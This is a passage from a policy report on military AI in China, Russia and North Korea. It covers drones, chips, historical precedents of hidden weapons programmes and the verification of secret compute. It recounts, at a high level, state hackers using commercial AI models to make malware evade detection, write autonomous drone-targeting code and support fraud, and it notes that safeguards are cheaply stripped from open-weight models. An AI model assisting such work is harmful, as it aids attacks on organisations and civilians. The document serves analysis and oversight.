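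Procurement records show the PLA advertising for suppliers and paying them, which does not support the suggestion by some American officials that military-civil fusion has turned every Chinese technology company into a branch of the PLA. Beijing would not have needed a national strategy if civilian companies already did whatever the military wanted. Many private companies had little experience of defence work and few of the security clearances it requires.

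Still, a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse. Article 30 of China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to help the police and state security agencies protect national security. The article does not mention the PLA, but a separate 2017 law requires all organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Companies also depend on officials for licences, loans and computing power.

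The United States also buys AI from private companies, but American suppliers can resist the military more than Chinese ones can. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, took the government to court and won one of its two cases. No Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused to work with the PLA, and the Communist Party controls the courts that would hear any legal challenge. Even if an American law and a Chinese law exempted the military in the same words, the Chinese military would probably get more cooperation from its suppliers.

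### Whether civil rules slow the PLA's suppliers

Civil rules could hold back the PLA indirectly by weakening the companies that supply it. A developer that waits months to launch its chatbot loses revenue it could have spent on a better model. Some of the companies that gave up on generative AI after reading the 2023 rules might have become military suppliers.

Political training could also make a model less useful for intelligence work. If an analyst asks what voters in Taiwan think, a model trained to give "correct" answers to political questions may repeat the party's position. No public test shows how serious this problem is for the PLA.

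The PLA has ways around most of these obstacles. A company can deliver a model to a military customer before regulators approve the public version, because the filing rules do not apply to the military one. The PLA can also download an open-weight model and retrain it, and the notice of October 2024 called for that kind of local adaptation. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model. Retraining a model to discuss Taiwan frankly might be harder, since the PLA would have to supply any information the developer had left out.

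Ding and Anderson reported in November that hacking ability had been cut in recent Chinese models. Four months earlier, the PLA had been looking for a model that could support attacks. The cuts could set the PLA back if it had to rely on new public releases.

But the PLA can keep using older models, whose weights remain available, and can add its own hacking data. Developers might also give it unreleased versions.

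The evidence therefore better supports the view that the PLA gets commercial models largely free of the civil rules. The PLA still needs its own servers to run them, because a secret military network cannot safely send its questions to a company's public data centre. The notice of January 2026 was a request for some of these servers. A shortage of chips is likely to limit such a system more than any rule about chatbots does.

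The PLA's exemption gives some support to the race argument, because China's heavy regulation of chatbots is no reason to think that its military will fall behind. But American rules also exempt military use, so the PLA's exemption does not mean that they put the Pentagon at a disadvantage. It is fairer to compare the PLA with the Pentagon, and DeepSeek with OpenAI.

### Weaknesses that rules do not explain

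The PLA's difficulties with AI seem to have more to do with hardware, data and management than with China's rules. The PLA is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to the 2026 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress. *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), a UA.News article relaying CNBC's account, adds that Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei still trail Nvidia. If Chinese chips met the PLA's needs, it would have less reason to get round American controls.

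The commission's finding can also support the opposite worry. If the PLA is getting restricted chips through smuggling, it is less short of chips than it would be with only China's own production. A company that trains models for the PLA may also benefit from renting chips in overseas data centres, but the military would take a risk by putting secret data on a foreign server.

In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts and found complaints about other problems, such as poor data, unreliable networks and inadequate testing. The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has little combat data of its own. Exercises can provide some, but they may train a system for an enemy that behaves as the PLA's planners imagine. The articles are useful because the experts were writing for Chinese readers, although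 experts who want larger budgets have a reason to dwell on shortcomings.

Corruption is another problem. From 2017 to 2022, Li Shangfu ran the department that buys and develops the PLA's weapons. He then became defence minister, and the party expelled him in 2024 for taking bribes. If officials accepted poor equipment in return for bribes, the PLA may have AI systems that work much worse than their contracts specified. Outsiders cannot measure the damage, and the purge may eventually improve procurement by frightening the officials who remain.

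A better commercial model would help with some of these problems more than others. It could quickly help a cyber unit, which needs little more than computers and skilled staff to use it. It would do less for a missile brigade with faulty sensors or a drone unit that lacks realistic training data.

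## What is known of Russia's military AI

Russia has the recent combat data that the PLA lacks, but it is short of advanced chips and has no model close to the world's most capable. Its government speaks openly about its military AI ambitions, and Ukrainian engineers have taken apart many of its drones. Much less is public about its budgets, command software and military work on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

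### What Moscow declares

Russia adopted its national AI strategy in 2019 and revised it in February 2024. The strategy names the United States and China as the leading powers and does not aim to compete with them in frontier research. Moscow prefers to adapt models that others have built, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

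In February 2026 President Vladimir Putin set up a commission on AI whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service. A bill the government published for comment in March would regulate civilian AI but exempt defence and security, much as Chinese and European rules do.

Russia's defence ministry has an AI department. According to RUSI's *Struggling, Not Crumbling*, the department's head, Vasilii Yelistratov, says that technology passes in both directions between the military and civilian industry. In August 2024 the ministry founded Rubicon, an elite drone unit and training centre. In 2025 the ministry created a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems.

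In October 2026 Russia's defence ministry announced a service that gives drone developers processed combat footage for training AI. More than 40 organisations were already using it, according to *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. Teslova's *Russian defense minister says Moscow developing AI system* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, also promised AI-assisted decisions in air defence by November.

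Such promises have a poor record. In 2021 the drone maker Kronshtadt presented an aircraft that would command a swarm of up to ten smaller drones. Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used such a swarm in combat, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

### What recovered drones show

Captured weapons are better evidence, because their makers did not choose what to reveal. The most important is the V2U, a small attack drone. Ukrainian military intelligence says it can search for and select targets by itself (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). Its computer, mounted on a Chinese circuit board, is Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small, low-power module that can run AI programs on the drone itself.

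UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported that V2U drones Ukraine intercepted in the summer of 2025 carried mobile-phone modems and that operators could take manual control. Bondar writes that drones recovered that October and November had no modem or other link to the outside. Nobody could have steered those drones after launch, and they had no control link to jam. She concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

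The missing modem shows that the drone flew without an operator, but not how well it selected targets. Calibre Defence notes that the hardware could detect and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if its developers had trained the models well. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. If the report is accurate, the drones could act without an operator but could not be relied on to avoid attacking civilians.

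Simpler autonomy is far more common. The Molniya, a drone made of foam and plywood, originally cost about $300. Its operator locks onto a target, and if jamming then breaks the connection, the onboard computer keeps steering towards the target. It follows a moving shape that stands out from the background, without recognising it as a tank or a bus. Bondar cites reports of about 2,200 launches of one Molniya model in September 2025, compared with 400 of the Lancet, a more sophisticated drone that costs around $50,000.

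Some Molniyas may since have become more autonomous. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes one that hit a Ukrainian facility and contained only a camera and a computer, with no visible control antenna. The evidence that the Lancet is autonomous is weaker. Its maker advertises better automatic targeting, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one celebrated strike thought a person had steered the drone to the end.

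Bondar also analysed a Ukrainian database of parts from recovered Russian drones. She identified 705 components that could support AI. American companies had designed or made 57 per cent of the processors among them, and Chinese companies accounted for less than 9 per cent of the components. These figures are based on where manufacturers have their headquarters, but the parts mostly reach Russia through China and Hong Kong. The figures also include any processor that could in theory run AI, so they do not show how many drones use it.

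*Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile* (2026), an OECD entry with a machine-written summary, reports that Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer, in Russia's new C-71 cruise missile. Its presence suggests that the missile uses AI, but doesn't show what for. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia says it does not sell the modules in Russia and would cut off any distributor that broke export controls. Small computers sold for cameras and robots are much harder to keep out of a country than racks of data-centre chips.

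### What remains hidden

Russia's ten-year armament programme is classified. Putin said in June 2025 that the next one should make wide use of AI, but outsiders cannot see how much funding AI will get or inspect the defence ministry's training data. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, the military links drone footage to each operator's personal number, partly to stop units from falsifying their results. If this works, developers will have unusually reliable records of which strikes hit their targets.

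Command systems are harder to judge than drones because they are captured less often. One Russian system for directing troops went into production by 2018 and then failed in the field, with unreliable data links and little resistance to jamming. Its apparent successor, Svod, was due to begin trials in late 2025. The ministry says Svod has made operations more effective, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

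Russian military assessments rate the country's computer vision at 6 to 9 on a nine-point technical readiness scale, but its language AI at 1 to 3. Yet in July 2026 the defence ministry said that command staff were using a reference system based on a large language model every day, according to TASS's *Russia’s top brass discusses how Army embraces AI, trains drone specialists* (2026). The system may be little more than a tool for searching regulations. It may also run on a foreign model, since CSIS found Russian developers adapting France's Mistral, China's Qwen and America's Llama for military use.

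The most worrying possibility is that Russia could bring AI into nuclear command and control. A research paper described by Defense One (2021) suggested that it might, but this was a forecast, and examining captured drones could not confirm or refute it.

### Whether Russia could build a frontier model in secret

Under the 2024 strategy, Russia aims to raise its computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop (10^18 operations a second) by 2030. The starting figure is close to the combined 2022 scores of Russia's machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers, so it probably counts high-precision arithmetic. An H100 chip does about 67 trillion high-precision operations a second, but roughly 1,000 trillion of the lower-precision operations used in AI training. The table gives the capacity figures under both the high-precision and lower-precision readings, with the time each capacity would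 need for 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law.

| Official capacity | If it counts high-precision arithmetic | If it counts AI arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.073 exaflops (starting point) | About 1,100 H100s, 3 years | 73 H100s, 43 years |
| 1 exaflop (2030 target) | About 15,000 H100s, 11 weeks | 1,000 H100s, 3 years |

These times assume that every chip works at full speed on one job, but real training runs take two or three times as long. The threshold also no longer marks the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about five times as much computation to train.

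Russia may have much more computing capacity than is included in its strategy. Bondar cites reports that Indian companies shipped it servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips, which would be 10,000 chips at $30,000 each. Working together at realistic speeds, they could reach California's training compute threshold in about a year, but would need three to five years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. No public evidence shows that the chips all went to one place, or that the military got any of them.

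Sanctions have left Russia largely dependent on China for advanced computing hardware. China and Hong Kong supplied about 22 per cent of Russia's imported graphics processors and other advanced parts in 2021 and 92 per cent in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis republished by To Vima. Tom's Hardware reports that Sber, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat model, relies on stockpiled Western chips and Chinese alternatives, and wants more chips from China. But Chinese developers are short of chips themselves, so Beijing has reason to limit exports.

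Russia's public models are weak. In late 2025 the best of them ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users compare models. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, calls GigaChat and similar projects niche products, mainly for the state. Moscow could be hiding something better, but a secret model trained from scratch to match the best American models is very unlikely. It would need the same scarce chips as the public ones and draw on the same researchers, many of whom have emigrated.

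Rather than train a new model, Russia could much more easily download a leading Chinese open-weight model and retrain it in secret for hacking or military planning. That would need far less computing power and might put Russia less than a year behind the frontier. Russia could also steal an American model's weights. In either case, a shortage of chips would limit how many copies it could run.

If American restrictions slowed frontier AI development in the United States, and Chinese developers had less to learn from as a result, Russia would have weaker models to download. Russia would gain from an American halt only in that its gap with the United States would shrink.

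Some autonomy in weapons takes little computing power, so it would be easier to develop in secret. The V2U drone reportedly uses YOLOv5, a free program that recognises objects in images. Its developer, Ultralytics, says training takes one to eight days on a single Nvidia V100, a chip released in 2017. Even an eight-day run involves fewer than 10^20 operations, about a millionth of California's threshold. Russian companies could do this work in ordinary offices, and dozens probably do.

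Russia is therefore almost certainly building AI weapons in secret, but this is a poor argument against limits on frontier training. American companies could still build drones that recognise tanks under those limits, and lifting the limits would not stop Russia from building them.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Much of the distrust of Russian promises goes back to a weapons programme that Moscow ran in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had helped to write. President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification.

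The convention does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet leadership expanded its programme instead of disarming. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat did make them, which gave its laboratories and fermentation plants a believable purpose, but it also developed plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases as weapons, alongside the military's own laboratories. By the late 1980s it employed around 30,000 people at dozens of sites, including an anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

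On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The US government voiced its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them, and some respected Western scientists found the official story plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, later led the team that disproved it. In 1994 his team showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak.

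Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described an organisation far larger than Western governments had imagined. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied everything and kept them out of some rooms. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, had helped to organise the deception. He moved to the United States in 1992 and, as Ken Alibek, confirmed and added to Pasechnik's account.

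President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992, banned further work in April and said in May that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. In September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to inspect one another's sites. Foreign teams visited several of Biopreparat's former plants over the next two years. But Russia never let them into its military laboratories, and it complained about what its own inspectors had seen at American and British sites. The visits soon stopped. The State Department still says that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Moscow denies.

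Biopreparat's real purpose stayed hidden for about fifteen years, and Moscow did not admit that it had cheated until two decades after signing the convention. Western intelligence agencies had suspected some of the military laboratories since the 1970s, but they did not grasp the size of the programme or Biopreparat's part in it. The Sverdlovsk accident gave them a strong clue, but they needed an insider to explain it.

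### How far the precedent applies to AI

Civilian cover is probably the feature of a secret biological weapons programme that would transfer most easily to AI. A fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a data centre can train a chatbot or a hacking model. Hiding a military project may even be easier with AI, because chips can switch from civilian to military work overnight without leaving physical traces, as anthrax does in a fermenter's pipes. A state could show visitors the data centre and hide only what the computers were doing.

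Some kinds of AI work, such as training a drone to recognise vehicles or retraining a downloaded model, need only a few rooms, as work on a pathogen does. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips and enough electricity to run them. Russia would also have to import nearly all the chips, whereas the Soviet Union could build most of what Biopreparat needed at home. A secret frontier project would therefore involve many foreign suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

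A large staff does not guarantee that a secret programme will be exposed. Tens of thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, and for fifteen years none of them gave Western governments a full account. Secrecy rules kept most employees from learning about more than their own part of the work. An AI laboratory could operate with a few hundred staff, though they would probably understand more of what they were building.

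It is harder to prove that an AI programme has stopped than that a biological weapons programme has. Inspectors can watch engineers dismantle an anthrax plant, but they cannot be sure that nobody has kept a copy of a model's weights.

Using a weapon in war makes it harder to keep secret. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons in reserve, so no enemy ever recovered and examined one. Russia uses its autonomous drones every day, and Ukraine had described the V2U in detail by June 2025. A system for planning operations or breaking into networks could stay secret much longer.

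The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that Moscow was willing to cheat on a huge scale when nobody could inspect its laboratories. It is weaker evidence that American restraint was a mistake. Nixon gave up biological weapons because he thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal, and there is no sign that the Soviet programme won Moscow a concession in any crisis. The same reasoning would not justify giving up AI-guided drones, which Russia launches by the thousand.

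## What is known of North Korea's military AI

North Korea discloses less about its military AI than the other three states do. Its government publishes photographs of drones that it calls intelligent. Ukrainian engineers have taken Russian drones apart, but no outside laboratory is known to have done the same with one of these. More is known about how North Korean hackers use American AI, because the companies that run the models can see what users type.

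### What state media show

In March 2025 the state news agency KCNA reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack and reconnaissance drones equipped with AI. Sobhan (2025), in *Kim Jong Un oversees tests of AI suicide drones*, quotes him as saying unmanned equipment and AI should be "top-prioritized". That September Kim watched a test of the Kumsong attack drone and ordered greater use of AI, according to Channels TV's *North Korea’s Kim Oversees Drone Test, Orders AI Development* (2025). At an exhibition in Pyongyang in October 2026 he demanded "absolute superiority" in drone technology, according to Dalmacija Danas' *Kim Jong-un pokazao novo oružje i poslao jasnu poruku*, which cites KCNA.

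| Event | Claim that rests only on state media | What outsiders infer from the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 test | The drones used AI | The drones hit their targets, but pictures cannot show what steered them |
| September 2025 test | The Kumsong drones were highly effective in combat | They may recognise targets by their shape |
| October 2026 exhibition | AI is the priority for new drones | One drone seems to hit a vehicle, and some small ones seem to use fibre-optic cable |

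The tests almost certainly took place, but it is much less certain whether AI guided any of the drones. The Korea Daily's *North Korea tests new suicide drone weapons, some possibly AI-powered* reports speculation that the drones can identify targets by sight, and notes that the March targets were modelled on South Korean tanks and an American armoured vehicle. Realistic targets would be useful for testing target-recognition software, but they also make for better propaganda and help human pilots practise. The fibre-optic cable is evidence against AI guidance, since it carries video to an operator who steers the drone by hand.

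Gândul's *Schimbare majoră de strategie la Phenian* considers advanced stealth drones with AI unlikely, because North Korea lacks high-performance chips and depends on smuggling or on imports from Russia and China. This is a good reason to doubt the large stealth-shaped aircraft at the exhibition, but a weaker one to doubt simple target recognition, which needs only a small computer like the one in Russia's V2U. North Korea could probably smuggle in a few hundred such computers.

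### What its scientists publish

Research papers are better evidence than KCNA, because scientists have to describe their methods. Hyuk Kim's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), published by the American website 38 North, traces the country's work back to Eunbyul, a 1998 program that played the board game Go. Kim found research on responding to Covid-19, keeping nuclear reactors safe, simulating war games and government surveillance, according to The Star's *North Korea's AI development raises concerns* (2024). He also thought sanctions might have made AI hardware harder to obtain.

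A paper on war games shows that someone in North Korea understands the technique, but not that the army uses it. The most sensitive military work would probably never appear in a journal.

Some of this research had foreign help. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) examines these partnerships, which matter because a UN Security Council resolution of November 2016 prohibits most scientific cooperation with North Korea. Across all subjects, most foreign co-authors of North Korean scientists have worked at Chinese universities. A North Korean researcher who spends two years in a Chinese laboratory can learn to use computers that are scarce at home, even if the joint papers contribute nothing to a weapon.

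### Electricity, chips and stolen money

South Korea's statistics agency estimates that North Korea generated about 25 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, an average of 2.9 gigawatts and less than a twentieth of the South's output. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would draw about 140 megawatts, or 5 per cent of that average, and could do as much computation in roughly five months as was used to train Grok 4. Kim could divert that much power from homes and factories, but keeping the supply steady would be harder because the grid is unreliable and depends heavily on hydropower.

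At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $3 billion. North Korean hackers have stolen sums of that size. UN experts investigated 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks from 2017 to 2023 that took about $3 billion, mostly in cryptocurrency. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. But the hackers lose part of the money when they launder it, and an AI project would have to compete with missiles and warheads for the rest.

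The main obstacle is the chips. North Korea cannot make them, so it would have to smuggle in about 12,500 servers with eight chips each, along with networking equipment and spare parts. Chinese companies with much better access to suppliers are struggling to get enough chips. North Korea also has few engineers, if any, who have managed a training run on that scale. It would therefore be very unlikely to build its own frontier model, even if the government made it a priority.

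Running someone else's model takes far less computing power than training one. A model with 2 trillion parameters, about the size of the largest Chinese open-weight models, takes up 1 terabyte if each parameter is stored in four bits. Two eight-chip servers have enough memory to hold it, and their 16 chips would cost less than $500,000. North Korea could smuggle in that many chips or rent them abroad through a front company. It could also have its workers in China or Russia open accounts with American AI services under false names, as some North Koreans have already done.

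### How North Korean hackers use American models

Most of North Korea's state hackers work for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, its military intelligence agency. South Korea put the North's cyber force at about 8,400 people in 2024, up from 6,800 two years earlier. In March 2025 Daily NK, an outlet in Seoul with sources inside the North, reported that the bureau was opening a research centre for AI-assisted hacking. The report relied on unnamed sources, and no government has published evidence for it.

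Google has more direct evidence from its Gemini models. Google (2025) reported in November that state-backed hackers from North Korea and other countries had tried to use AI to scout targets, write deceptive emails and extract stolen data. Six months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described heavier use. APT45, a group that Google attributes to North Korea, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether code that exploited them worked. Google concluded that the group could hardly have managed its large collection of attack tools without AI.

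The prompts show sustained work on hacking tools, but not how many attacks succeeded as a result. The flaws APT45 was studying were already public, so organisations could have protected themselves from many of them by installing updates promptly.

North Koreans also use American AI to earn money. Thousands of them take remote programming jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send most of their wages home. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives had used Claude in such schemes, according to Plushcap's summary, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025). Anthropic said some could not write basic code or professional English without the model.

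### How Russian actors use them

The Russian cases are closer to weapons development. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a hacking group whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group used Claude to check whether security software had detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until it went undetected. It targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. It stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built.

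A separate team of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones meant to choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team trained its image recognition on footage from Ukraine, tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. Anthropic found no sign that the team had flown the swarm. The freelancers said they were funded by the Russian defence ministry and two other state bodies, but Anthropic could not confirm this.

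A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find Chinese and Hong Kong middlemen who could supply European equipment despite export controls. Google found that hackers linked to Russia had used AI to disguise malware by padding it with harmless code. In one program, the padding checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times.

Some Russians may use American models without knowing it. Anthropic says DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as its own. One of those customers was handling data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry.

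Of the six weapons cases that Anthropic describes, three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The lack of a North Korean case is weak evidence that North Korea isn't doing such work, because a careful user could hide their nationality or run a Chinese model offline. Outsiders cannot check the companies' reports because only the companies have the records, and the companies have some reason to choose cases that make their monitoring look effective.

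The Yemeni case may be the best guide to what North Korea could do. A cell in northern Yemen had Claude write guidance software for rockets and missiles, dividing the work among several copies of the model as it might among a team of engineers. The cell test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built a simulation tool that worked without Claude.

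### What foreign use means for the race argument

Like Russia, North Korea has no frontier AI programme that could overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. It benefits from American advances by using what others build, so a slowdown would also leave its hackers with weaker tools.

Rules about access could hinder those hackers more than a limit on research would, while slowing American progress less. North Korean operatives would find it harder to fool a company that had to verify its customers' identities, and a delay before releasing a new model to the public would give American software companies time to repair flaws the model can find.

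The best objection to shutting North Korea out of American AI services is that its hackers can switch models. Anthropic reports that staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's strongest public model and turned to American models with weaker safeguards. One network that Anthropic banned returned within days. If North Korea can download a Chinese model that is less than a year behind the American ones, losing access to American services might delay its hackers by less than a year.

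A moratorium would also weaken defenders, the Free Beacon's objection to halting AI, if Chinese open-weight models kept improving while American ones stood still.

### The secret uranium programme

North Korea has hidden one weapons programme while inspectors were watching another. A country can make a bomb from plutonium, which forms in a reactor, or from uranium enriched in centrifuges. Satellites can detect the heat from a reactor, but centrifuges use little power and fit inside an ordinary-looking building.

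In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded from samples that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites. The crisis ended in October 1994 with the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its Yongbyon reactor, its plutonium extraction plant and the construction of two larger reactors. In return, an American-led consortium was to build two modern power reactors and supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished.

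Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and could confirm that the freeze was holding. They sealed equipment, installed cameras and monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods. But they had no right to search the rest of the country, and North Korea did not have to accept full inspections until the new reactors were well advanced. None of the frozen sites was for enrichment, although the framework did commit North Korea to take steps to carry out a 1992 agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment plants.

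North Korea meanwhile obtained centrifuges from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, said there were about two dozen. For a time, American analysts suspected the wrong site, a set of tunnels at Kumchang-ri that they thought might hold a secret reactor. An American team visited in 1999 and found the tunnels empty.

In October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly told officials in Pyongyang that Washington knew about a secret enrichment programme. The Americans say the officials admitted it, but North Korea denies that they did. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month, extracted the plutonium from the stored rods and tested its first bomb in 2006.

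The CIA told Congress in November 2002 that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for at least two bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. In 2007 a senior intelligence official told senators that the agencies had only moderate confidence in a production-scale programme. In November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and two colleagues a modern hall at Yongbyon with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges.

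The hall was in a building that inspectors had been able to visit until North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. Hecker thought the North Koreans must have developed the centrifuges somewhere else first, because they had finished the hall so quickly. He could not confirm that the machines were running. In September 2024 state media published photographs of Kim in another centrifuge hall, which the IAEA linked to Kangson, near Pyongyang. Experts still disagree about how advanced the programme was in 2002 and where the early work took place.

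They also disagree about whether Washington was right to let the framework collapse. The CIA had estimated that the two larger reactors, which North Korea never finished, would produce about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for dozens of bombs. Critics say the United States gave up a verifiable freeze because of a plant that was still years from producing anything. Others answer that Washington could not keep supplying oil to a government that was secretly developing another way to make a bomb.

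An AI agreement could have the same weakness if inspectors saw only the data centres that a state declared, because the state could retrain a downloaded model elsewhere. But North Korea would gain much less from this than it did from enriching uranium, because a retrained model would not replace a frontier model in the way that a uranium bomb can replace a plutonium bomb.

### The end of UN monitoring

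From 2009 a UN panel of up to eight experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. It traced ships, bank accounts, stolen cryptocurrency and weapons parts, and published most of what it found. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate, while China abstained and the other 13 Security Council members voted in favour. The panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions remain in force, but the UN no longer has an expert panel to report breaches.

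The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight allied countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that October. In 2025 it estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025. Russia and China cannot block the team's reports, but they can dismiss them more easily than the old panel's, because that panel included Russian and Chinese experts.

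Anthropic notes that governments, UN panels and outside researchers have historically uncovered weapons work of this kind, often from recovered hardware. AI companies now provide some of the information these investigators used to gather. A company can detect a weapons designer before he has built anything, but only if he uses its models.

### What Russia and North Korea exchange

Russia had good reason to want the UN panel gone, because it was buying North Korean weapons in breach of the sanctions. The new team reported in May 2025 that North Korea had sent Russia millions of artillery rounds, at least 100 ballistic missiles and thousands of soldiers. In return, Russia had supplied air defence and jamming equipment and shared missile-strike data that helped North Korea improve its guidance systems.

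South Korean intelligence estimates that more than 16,000 North Korean troops have gone to Russia, according to Dalmacija Danas. They have faced drones and electronic jamming in combat, which gives their army experience that China's lacks. In June 2025 Kyrylo Budanov, then Ukraine's military intelligence chief, said that Russia was helping North Korea produce long-range attack drones. Ukraine has an interest in publicising such help, but its forces have direct access to captured soldiers and weapons.

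The evidence that Russia has transferred AI is weaker. In March 2025 Kim inspected a radar aircraft that, according to Sobhan, appeared to be a modified Russian Il-76. North Korea's state airline already owned aircraft of that type, so the airframe does not prove a new delivery, though Russia may have helped with the radar. No public evidence shows that Russia has shared target-recognition software or the combat footage it uses to train such software. Russia could send either on a single hard drive, which investigators would be much less likely to find than a shipload of shells.

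## How an undeclared AI programme could be detected, and what would stay hidden

A government that suspects a rival of secret AI work may want to know whether the rival has a large undeclared computing site, whether a known site is used only as its owner says, or whether a weapon contains a particular AI function, such as choosing its own targets. An undeclared site is the easiest to detect, because it contains tens of thousands of chips and uses as much electricity as a small city. Checking a known site is harder, because the same chips can train a chatbot one week and a hacking model the next. A weapon is the hardest to check, because the function is mostly software, which an army can change after the inspectors have left.

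Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI weapons, they expected the same effort to improve verification only from "very limited" to "limited". Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers will be able to train a large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. The forecast therefore allows for unfavourable technical developments, but it depends on governments paying for the work and letting in each other's equipment.

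### Following the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend looking for a secret data centre by tracking the chips that it would need rather than by searching for the building. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and a covert building may be hard to recognise. Inspectors would count chips as they left the factory or at declared sites, then use security cameras to check that nobody moved them.

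A chip could also help to prove its own location by answering signals from servers in known places. The delay in its reply would show the maximum distance between the chip and the server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart think today's chips probably need better protection against this.

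Existing records have large gaps. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of those, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

The median estimate of smuggled chips would fill six sites of 100,000 chips each. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, but a government hiding a project could use chips that no seller had recorded as going to China. It could also use Chinese-made chips, which American companies' records do not cover.

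AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* addresses this problem through a fictional scenario, meant as a recommendation, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, partly through the customer records of Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC.

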